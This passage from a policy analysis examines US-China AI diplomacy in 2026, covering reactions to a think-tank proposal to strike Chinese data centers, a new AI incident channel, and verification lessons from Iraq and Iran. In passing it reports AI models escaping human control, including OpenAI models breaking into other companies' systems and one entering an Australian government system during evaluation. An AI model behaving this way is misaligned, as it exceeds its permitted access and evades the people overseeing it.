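| September 20 | | Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discuss AI in New York |
| September 23–25 | | Xi visits the United States, and the governments agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 10 | | Bessent says the coming Shenzhen summit will advance the dialogue |
| November 16 | The Commerce Department tightens its chip rules | |
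| November 19 | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing were already moving toward talks on AI when the strike story broke. Stokes writes in the CNAS report itself that the May summit had improved the prospects for such talks. By September 6, the two governments were preparing a formal round on AI safety for mid-September, according to a Reuters report cited in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026) by the Taiwanese outlet yam News.

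Bessent and He met in New York on September 20, during an eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the trade-talks mechanism, the state broadcaster 央视新闻 reported. The 2024 Geneva meeting doesn't contradict that claim, because it took place outside the mechanism. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and diplomats often use "candid" when they have disagreed.

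At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

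In its announcement, China promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had set a separate date for the round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

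Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. Their full agenda included farm exports, tariffs and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There seems to be no public account of a separate AI session, either in Shenzhen or by early December. Officials may have treated the leaders' meeting as the promised round, held a separate session without announcing it, or missed the date.

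The Shenzhen summit produced limited results. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which he called "very important", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

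The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view rather than an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. If only Washington says there was a commitment, it will have trouble holding Beijing to it.

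So the talks survived the September controversy, but they have produced little that either side could break.

### What Chinese readers heard

Chinese officials can only react to the proposal as it reaches them, and the way it was described had changed by the time most people read about it. CNAS (2026) introduced *Superpowers and AGI* in its September 2 digest as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries, but the headlines two days later were about bombs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later listed the report in its database of AI incidents and hazards under the title *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, with an AI-written summary.

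| Source | How it put the idea |
|---|---|
| Stokes's recommendation, in CNAS | An exercise to "test when and how the United States might intervene" |
| The Star | US "urged to consider" military strikes |
| Wilkins | "Time To Consider Military Strikes" |
| yam News | Think tank lists bombing as an option |
| 观察者网 | Think tank "proposes attacking" Chinese data centers |
| OECD | Think tank "proposes military strikes" |

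Stokes discussed strikes both in the report and at the September 3 event, so the journalists did not invent them. "Urged to consider" is a fair summary of his remarks at the event, but "proposes attacking" presents an option he wanted officials to study as the course he recommended. The mildest Chinese-language version came from Taiwan and the harshest from the mainland, where the wording mattered most.

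Chinese readers got some of the context. The phrase "reckless in the extreme" in the headline on 观察者网 (Guancha) echoes William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington. He had said that it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centers because of how China might someday use them, so anyone who read past the headline learned that Americans disagreed about the idea. But Guancha left out Stokes's recommendation that Washington create an AI channel with Beijing. Including it might have made him look less hostile to diplomacy.

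Guancha also acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a decision by the US government, but argued that discussing strikes so openly still "poisons the atmosphere." That claim sums up the critics' case, but a news site's assertion doesn't show that any official has become less willing to cooperate.

### Hu Xijin's answer

The fiercest Chinese response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. In a September 5 essay, he wrote that if the United States attacked data centers in China, Beijing should regard it as a declaration of war. He said China should then hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and extend its retaliation to the American mainland. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear forces, which he called its final card in a military confrontation, according to yam News.

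Hu said he did not want a war and argued that only the prospect of terrible consequences would deter an attack. This is ordinary deterrence, and MAIM's supporters justify their own threats in much the same way. But they expect a threatened country to reassure its rival by opening its data centers to inspection, whereas Hu responded with a bigger threat. If Chinese leaders reason as he does, talk of sabotage would lead China to add missiles rather than become more transparent.

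Neither Hu nor Stokes speaks for his government, but foreign readers may suspect otherwise. Hu wrote that no one should dismiss the idea of strikes as a private fantasy, since its author had served on the White House's national security staff. An American could say much the same about Hu, and could write a headline about a Chinese editor proposing to bomb data centers in the United States.

China censors its media, so the authorities at least tolerated this coverage in the weeks before Xi's visit. Perhaps they thought it was harmless, or found it useful to show Chinese readers American hostility just before Xi arrived, so that he would look like the more reasonable party. Either explanation would suggest that officials knew about the proposal and did not consider it a reason to cancel the visit.

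### Whether Beijing objected

China's foreign ministry does not seem to have commented publicly on the CNAS report, and there is no public sign that Chinese negotiators raised it, though they had several opportunities.

On September 28, at the Chinese foreign ministry's first regular briefing after the summit, reporters asked mostly about the results of the visit and AI governance, according to Sina's *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会 记者们都在问什么？* (2026). One suggested that the new dialogue reflected American ideas more than Chinese ones, because it was limited to safety and warnings. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, defended the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Sputnik's account of the exchange, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), mentions no complaint about threats.

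China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent in November. He quoted the saying that "the road is tortuous" but the future is bright, and called for cooperation, including in technology, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

Chinese officials do complain about American AI policy. When a reporter asked on November 16 about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that no one should form "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that one of Xi's main requests in September was for looser chip controls. Beijing's known grievances are therefore about American efforts to deny China technology, which are official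 policy and already cost Chinese companies money. They don't appear to include sabotage, which no American official has proposed.

The silence is weak evidence, because a formal protest would have given a think tank's idea more importance and soured a visit that Beijing wanted to succeed. Officials may also have raised the matter in private. The leaders are able to leave awkward subjects out of their talks. Bessent told CNBC that the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, which had just happened, did not come up in Shenzhen in November, AsiaOne reported.

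### How much the survival of the talks proves

If Xi keeps a planned state visit and accepts a vague agreement, that is only weak evidence that talk of strikes hasn't made Beijing seriously less open about its AI, because he would probably do both even if it had. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent estimate that the talk does this harm, and puts the chance of the visit and agreement going ahead at 80 percent if it does and 90 percent if it doesn't. Learning that both went ahead should lower the estimate of harm to about 47 percent.

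A stronger claim is that such talk makes Beijing refuse to negotiate at all. If that were true, the chance of seeing what happened in September might be only 10 percent. The same evidence would therefore lower the probability that this claim is true from 50 percent to 10 percent. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why the episode is strong evidence against this claim and almost none against the weaker one.

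There are several reasons to think Xi would have come anyway. The proposal was unofficial, as even Guancha told its readers. The trip had been in preparation for months, and during it the leaders extended a trade truce and advanced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods on each side. By cancelling, China would have risked this progress on trade to punish the US government for something a private citizen had said. The AI talks were also held within the trade talks, so Beijing could not easily leave one without disrupting the other.

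The summer's AI incidents gave both governments another reason to talk. OpenAI's escaped models had broken into other companies' systems, which was fresh evidence that an AI accident could cross borders. Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that Bessent named agents that escape human control among the dangers the new dialogue would address. Roytburg reports that on September 23, the day Xi landed, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both asked the UN Security Council for faster sharing of information about incidents. This pressure to negotiate could have hidden any added reluctance that talk of strikes caused in Beijing in September.

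Agreeing to a channel also requires little of a government. There is no public information on who will staff it, what counts as a serious incident or what a government must do after a warning, as EconoTimes noted in November. China did not have to reveal where any of its chips were. Critics of sabotage doctrines expect the most harm when a country must open its data centers, so the September agreement does not test the most important part of their argument.

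Provocations in general don't seem to stop the meetings. They went ahead after the distillation accusation in September, and again in November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Those were acts of the US government, with direct consequences for Chinese companies. Since they didn't stop the leaders from meeting, there was no reason to expect a think-tank report to do so, and the fact that the meetings continued is little evidence of how the report affected Chinese attitudes.

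MAIM's supporters cannot claim the agreement as a success for threats either. Beijing accepted crisis communications and an incident channel within weeks of hearing about possible strikes, and fear may have helped. But the two presidents had ordered the AI talks in May, three months before CNAS published anything about bombing data centers. The general idea of sabotage had been public since 2025, so it is hard to find a period without such talk for comparison.

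The test also doesn't show how a government would respond to an official doctrine. If the White House announced that it would sabotage a Chinese project that came too close to AGI, Beijing could not dismiss the threat as one man's opinion, and Chinese negotiators would be meeting people who might carry it out. A government that ignores an individual's threat might well cancel a summit over an official one.

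### Signs of damage that official statements would hide

If talk of attack is harming negotiations, the first sign will probably be topics that the two sides leave out. A baseline is Bessent's November list of topics he expected to discuss, which were testing before release, human control and the incident channel. China's public summary of the dialogue named only "risks and benefits" and the channel. Human control came up in Shenzhen, but testing apparently did not, judging by the public accounts. If China refuses to discuss testing in later rounds, that would be a warning sign.

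A shallow dialogue would be ambiguous evidence that talk of attack discourages China from negotiating, because Washington is reluctant as well. During Xi's visit Trump wrote of AI policy that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His dislike of regulation may explain a shallow dialogue better than Chinese fear of attack. If China accepted an item and then dropped it soon after a new American threat, that would be stronger evidence than if it had never accepted the item.

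Who attends the talks is another sign. Bessent and He are economic officials, which makes sense for a first meeting but not for comparing tests of dangerous abilities. For that, China would eventually have to send engineers who know how its models work. If it sent them to meetings with other countries but not to meetings with Americans, that would suggest a problem specific to the United States. Meetings of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, are an obvious place to look for this difference. But Beijing already restricts travel by some AI researchers to keep their skills at home, so the engineers' absence from talks with Americans would not prove that it fears sabotage.

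Data centers are harder to hide and slower to move. Only seventeen days passed between Stokes's remarks and the New York meeting, too few to relocate a large site, so Chinese construction in 2026 cannot yet settle the question. The early signs do not suggest panic. In the week of Stokes's remarks, yam News ran a headline that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reportedly planned to add five to six gigawatts of computing capacity in Inner Mongolia. That is roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors, and a developer that expected an attack would be unlikely to put so much in one region. But ByteDance presumably made these plans long before anyone in Washington held an event about bombing data centers, so its next plans will be more informative.

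Chinese officials might also begin to say, as the retired editor Hu has, that an attack on a data center would mean war. So far they have left that to him. If the defense ministry said it, a private American proposal would have led to an official Chinese threat, and negotiators on both sides would have to deal with that threat.

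## Whether verification can work when inspectors' data could guide an attack

A limit on AI development would require more openness than the incident channel, because each government would want proof that the other was complying. Each would also worry that its rival might use the proof it received to plan an attack.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this problem to explain why states seldom limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone. They model a bargain between a state that might arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough that the rival would probably catch any cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. If catching cheating requires more openness than the state can safely allow, no deal will work, however much both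 sides would gain from one.

States can avoid the problem if they can check compliance with their own spies and satellites. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 had no inspections, because battleships took years to build, in open shipyards. The same powers never managed to limit their armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so a limit on bombers would have required inspectors. Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its military stocks had fallen, and the head of its navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

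Negotiators can also design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American weapons factories. For the 1987 treaty, the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged they would catch enough.

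In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. In practice inspections reveal more, and monitoring has to be closer when cheating would bring a quick or decisive advantage. This makes an AI agreement harder to reach if MAIM's supporters are right that automated research could turn a short lead into dominance, because even a brief violation could then be disastrous.

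AI also has civilian uses, which makes inspections harder. A later study of 24 weapons technologies compared how easily observers could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and businesses used each technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, and many states have accepted such visits. By the late 1970s, space technology had become widely used, and its military uses had become hard to tell from its civilian ones. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the talks failed.

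The study predicted that military AI would fall into the same "dead zone". Inspectors would have to examine a system's inner workings to learn what it was for, and that might reveal the secrets of many other systems. The study suggested that states regulate how they use such technology rather than who has it, although they could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

This forecast may be too pessimistic about limits on the largest training runs. A military AI system can be software that looks like any other, but satellites can find the data centers that train leading models. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips in those centers are doing.

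### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how a threat of sabotage could either prevent an agreement or help to make one possible. The numbers are invented.

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, from 0 for none to 1 for complete access, and let *M* be the minimum needed to catch cheating. The inspected country fears that its rival will use the data for an attack, which has probability *s* and would cause a loss of *V*. The expected loss from monitoring is therefore *s* × *m* × *V*. The country will want to accept no more monitoring than necessary, so it will set *m* equal to *M*. If the deal's benefit is *B*, the country gains from it only if *s* × *M* × *V* is at most *B*, so *M* can be no higher than *B*/(*sV*).

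Suppose that *B* is 10 and *V* is 100.

| Illustrative case | *s* | *M* | Highest acceptable *M* | Expected cost | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack seems unlikely | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4 | Yes |
| Attack seems likely | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 | No |
| Attack seems likely, but the threat also deters cheating | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 7.5 | Yes |

Critics of sabotage doctrines expect a public threat to move the two countries from the first row to the second. MAIM's supporters can reply that the threat also discourages cheating, because a country that expects to lose any secret project has less reason to start one. Inspectors then wouldn't have to look as hard, which would move the countries to the third row.

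With these values of *B* and *V*, a deal is possible as long as *s* times *M* is no more than 0.1. That product is 0.04 in the first row, so *s* could rise to 0.25 before the deal failed, even if the threat deterred no cheating. If *s* rises to 0.5, *M* has to fall by at least half. The two camps disagree about which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either for AI.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives the MAIM reply some support. The worse a state expects to fare if caught cheating, the less certain detection has to be to deter it. But much depends on what would trigger an attack. If the United States threatened only projects that broke an agreement, and China believed this, China could comply and have little to fear from inspectors. A threat against any project that comes too close to superintelligence is more worrying, because China might keep to the agreement and still become a target.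 Barnett and Scher list "credible non-aggression" among the mechanisms that might help countries move from mutual threats to a verified agreement.

Inspections can also make an attack less likely, a benefit the calculation does not include. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognized that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. MAIM's supporters hope that AI inspections would reassure rivals in the same way.

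### Iraq's inspectors and American intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. By 1999 inspectors had largely succeeded. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports a UN panel's finding that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated". But during those years, the United States was also helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents try to overthrow him.

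American intelligence used the inspections for its own purposes. According to Time, a leading inspector, Scott Ritter, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide scanners for listening to Iraqi security units, and inspectors carried them in backpacks. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the inspectors then delivered the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. UNSCOM knew about this operation. In a separate one, American technicians installing equipment for UNSCOM's cameras hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer writes that UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and that the information had nothing to do with its search for weapons.

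Information collected by UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, may have guided an attack. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and a month later the analyst William Arkin wrote in The Washington Post that an "intelligence bonanza from UNSCOM" had helped persuade American security officials to target Saddam's internal security apparatus. FAIR, an American media watchdog, cites this among reports that UNSCOM's data helped to pick targets. These are press accounts, not official admissions, but a government would fear that data from AI inspectors could be used the same way.

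Coe and Vaynman argue that this fear explains much of Iraq's obstruction. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam, so inspectors who investigated it would have learned how to reach him. He also lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. Iraq mostly blocked visits to sites like these. On tapes that American forces later captured, Saddam's officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

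Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq could have proved its innocence and avoided the 2003 invasion. This seems too confident, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. American leaders might also have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

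Even so, Iraq is strong evidence that inspections can fail when the inspecting side is also trying to destroy what it inspects. Under pressure, Saddam let inspectors into the country and most of the weapons were destroyed, but he didn't open the places that mattered most to his survival. The UN panel recommended that future inspectors work for the UN wherever possible, instead of coming on loan from governments.

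### Iran after sabotage and war

Iran accepted extensive monitoring in its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, after years of American and Israeli talk of military action. This is probably the best precedent for MAIM's claim that a threatened country may accept monitoring, although Iran also received relief from sanctions. The monitoring covered civilian sites such as enrichment plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think access to those bases would have given the United States valuable information about targets. They cite a 2015 article titled "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

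President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran gradually abandoned its commitments, and in February 2021 it sharply reduced what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could see. It did this before that year's sabotage, so the sabotage can't be the only reason for Iran's secrecy.

In April 2021 an explosion or other apparent act of sabotage damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which the Stuxnet malware had attacked about a decade earlier. Iran responded two days later by telling the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility*. That was well above the 2015 deal's limit of 3.67 percent and closer to the roughly 90 percent that a bomb typically requires. A senior Iranian diplomat also promised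 to replace the damaged centrifuges and add 1,000 better ones, according to the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization.

That June, another apparent attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras and said it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used them to launch the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. IAEA head Rafael Grossi categorically rejected the idea. Gambrell (2021) noted in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* that Iran had offered no evidence.

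The dispute lasted six months. In December, the IAEA (2021) announced that it had agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera, with its inspectors present, before it installed new ones. Iran still kept the footage, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, the agreement did not explain what had happened to the data storage from a damaged camera. But it gave the two sides a practical way to deal with a suspicion that neither could disprove.

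Before the war of June 2025, inspectors knew Iran's declared nuclear sites well. They had seen design information for the buildings and carried out hundreds of inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. In May 2025, after visiting the underground plant at Fordow, two inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing its interior back to Vienna. The IAEA returned them twelve days later and maintains in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. In June, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow. Iran later barred the two inspectors.

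There doesn't seem to be public evidence that the attackers used the IAEA's data, and they could have learned a great deal from spies and satellites. But Iran didn't need proof to become suspicious, and China wouldn't either.

The attacks ended most inspections. The agency withdrew its staff for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September. Iran renounced them on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Later that month the United States and Israel attacked again, two days after Grossi attended American-Iranian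 talks in Geneva to advise on verification.

Iran still hasn't let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not proceed amid President Trump's "persistent, explicit, and public threats" to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and asked the agency to keep its information confidential.

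At an IAEA board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Both sides may have a point, because Iran has good reason to fear another attack, but a government that wanted to hide uranium would cite the same fear.

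Iran has been more open at sites where inspectors learn little. It first let them back into facilities that the 2025 attacks had not hit, according to the VCDNP (2026), a research center in Vienna. By the autumn of 2026, inspectors were visiting only the power plant at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. Iran had reported attacks on the Bushehr site that spring but still admitted inspectors in June and September. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since a well-known power plant holds fewer secrets than a bombed enrichment site.

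The attackers lost information too. When the war began, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA, which should verify such material every month, no longer knows where it is. Inspectors were also due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where that plant is.

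Iran is an imperfect guide to how China would respond to a doctrine, because Iran was responding to real attacks rather than published proposals. Its case still suggests that a state that sabotages a rival's AI should expect to know less about that AI afterward. Copies of a model are also much easier to move and hide than uranium.

### What AI inspectors would learn

Proposals for verifying AI agreements usually combine several methods, because a country could evade any one of them. Each method would reveal something useful to an attacker, but could often be redesigned to reveal less.

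| Method | What it could verify | What else it could reveal | A less revealing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | Declared chips have not moved | Which sites hold the most chips | Confirm only that a chip is in an agreed region |
| Usage records on chips | No training run exceeded a limit | When an important run is under way | Report only whether a run exceeded the limit |
| Site inspections | The number of chips and how they connect | The building's layout and security | Agree on a route and screen off the rest |
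| Energy data | Roughly how much computing a site does | How a site gets its power | Report monthly totals, after a delay |
| Network data | Whether several sites are training one model | Which sites depend on each other | Report only the volume of traffic |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted computer with a signature that only that chip can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the computer. The check can't show what the chip is computing or detect chips that nobody declared. Usage records would help with the first problem, and inspections and energy data would help with the second.

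The location of a large data center is often public, so reporting it may add little danger. Revealing which of a hundred data centers was training the most advanced model would be more sensitive, because under MAIM a rival would want to disable that one. A report that every site was within the limits would not identify that target, and might reassure the rival.

Some information also stays dangerous for longer. A record of last month's training run soon goes out of date, whereas a floor plan can be useful to an attacker for as long as the building stands. A country might therefore share usage data with a rival it distrusts while refusing to let the rival's inspectors into its data centers. The usage data could arrive late only if the agreement covered something slow, such as the construction of data centers. If a country could break out within weeks, a monthly report might come too late.

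The missile-factory sensor of 1987 is a good model for AI monitoring because it gave inspectors the answer to one question and no other information. In the illustrative calculation, a device that revealed a third as much to an attacker would cut the expected loss in the second row from 20 to about 6.7. A deal would then be possible again even if threats had no deterrent effect.

But both governments would have to trust the device. China could tamper with a device in its own data center, and the United States could have built a hidden function into it. The Treaty on Open Skies dealt with a similar problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the treaty's members used standard sensors with agreed resolutions for flights over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft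 before the flight or provide its own. AI monitors could follow the same principle, with the host supplying the building and power and both countries approving the equipment.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research may be better suited to cooperation between rivals than other kinds of AI safety work. They also warn that a participant could place backdoors (hidden means of access) in equipment that rivals develop together. American and Chinese engineers could check a prototype for backdoors at a neutral laboratory, without revealing anything about either side's real data centers.

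A third country or an international agency could also collect the data and tell each government only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off entirely if both sides trusted the intermediary to report honestly and keep spies out. After UNSCOM, China might reasonably doubt that an intermediary would keep spies out. An AI agency would be more credible if it never held the most sensitive data, because nobody could then steal that data from it.

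### China's suspicion of chip controls

In the summer of 2025, China showed how a proposal to monitor chips can look to the country being monitored. Nvidia had designed the H20 processor for Chinese customers, making it weak enough to comply with American export rules at the time. The US government restricted the chip in April, then agreed in July to let sales resume. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip.

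The regulator pointed to American proposals as grounds for suspicion. Members of Congress had introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require advanced chips for export to include a way to verify their location. The regulator also said that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that such features would make everyone less secure. China published no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature.

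Beijing may have had commercial motives, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips. But the suspicion was not absurd, because although the American bill was meant to catch smugglers, Chinese officials had no guarantee that Washington would never ask for more. An American government would surely ask similar questions about Chinese chips in its own data centers.

The matter remained unsettled in 2026. When Washington began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 that January, it required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they went to China. The test was meant to confirm that the chips met the export limits, but it also required every chip to pass through American hands first. Neither that test nor November's controls on rented chips gave China a way to check a chip for hidden functions, and the public accounts of that autumn's AI talks don't mention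 the subject.

A verification agreement could let a rival monitor chips, for example by having them report their location, without making them obey a remote shutdown command. Whoever controls such a command could use it for sabotage. China would accept the jointly controlled off-switches in the MAIM proposal only if it believed that Washington had no second, secret switch.

A partial remedy, suggested by the sample camera at Karaj, is for each country to pick monitoring devices at random from a shipment and take them apart. A manufacturer who hid something in many of the devices would then risk discovery. A simple device attached to a server would be easier to check this way than a processor with tens of billions of transistors. A separate device could also work with chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, which an American scheme built into Nvidia's processors would not cover.

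## Whether rivals will report incidents and share safety standards

The incident channel needs no inspectors or monitoring devices, but it relies on a government promptly volunteering bad news about its own country's AI to a rival whose strategists have discussed disabling it. Shared safety standards should be easier, because two countries can adopt the same test without telling each other how their models scored.

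### The channel as agreed

In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the results of Xi's September visit. The two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", but the list devotes only that sentence to the channel. The White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, is just as short, and neither government defines an incident.

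On September 20, Treasury Secretary Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Beijing had not publicly answered by the next day (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), but agreed within the week. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases a November 10 speech in which Bessent said the mechanism would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". The Chinese state news agency's account of the same speech (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026) mentions the AI dialogue but not the mechanism.

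| Question | What officials have said | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| What is the channel for? | Warnings of AI incidents | Whether it covers near misses, military uses and incidents in third countries |
| Who may send a warning? | Either government | Which offices send and answer, and whether a government may also ask questions |
| How serious must an incident be? | Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and of effects on national security | Who decides, and by what test |
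| What follows a warning? | Nothing | Whether the receiver must reply, offer help or hold off retaliating |
| What is the role of companies? | Nothing | Whether they must tell their government, and how soon |

In an interview published on October 3, a week after the announcement, Bessent still spoke of proposing a notification process and said he thought Beijing would agree (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). So the two governments seem to have agreed on a channel before agreeing on how it would work. They could settle the details when Trump and Xi meet again, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

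The threshold for reporting an incident will be hard to set. Wang Zhiyuan (2026) writes in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, that the main disagreement is over who judges whether a threat is serious, and that China does not want the United States to decide alone. Wang also cites a British count of 306 cases in July 2026 in which an AI system escaped its users' control. If every such case were reported, officials would receive about ten warnings a day and would soon stop reading them.

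One solution is to adapt a rule from nuclear safety. Under a convention adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, a country must give notice of a reactor accident if the radiation could reach another country and affect safety there. An AI version might require a warning whenever a model has entered, or seems likely to enter, systems in the other country. A government could follow this rule without revealing failures that stayed within its borders.

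But such a rule would leave out incidents in third countries. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Under the rule, Beijing would have had no right to a warning, though it would surely have wanted to know that an American model could do this.

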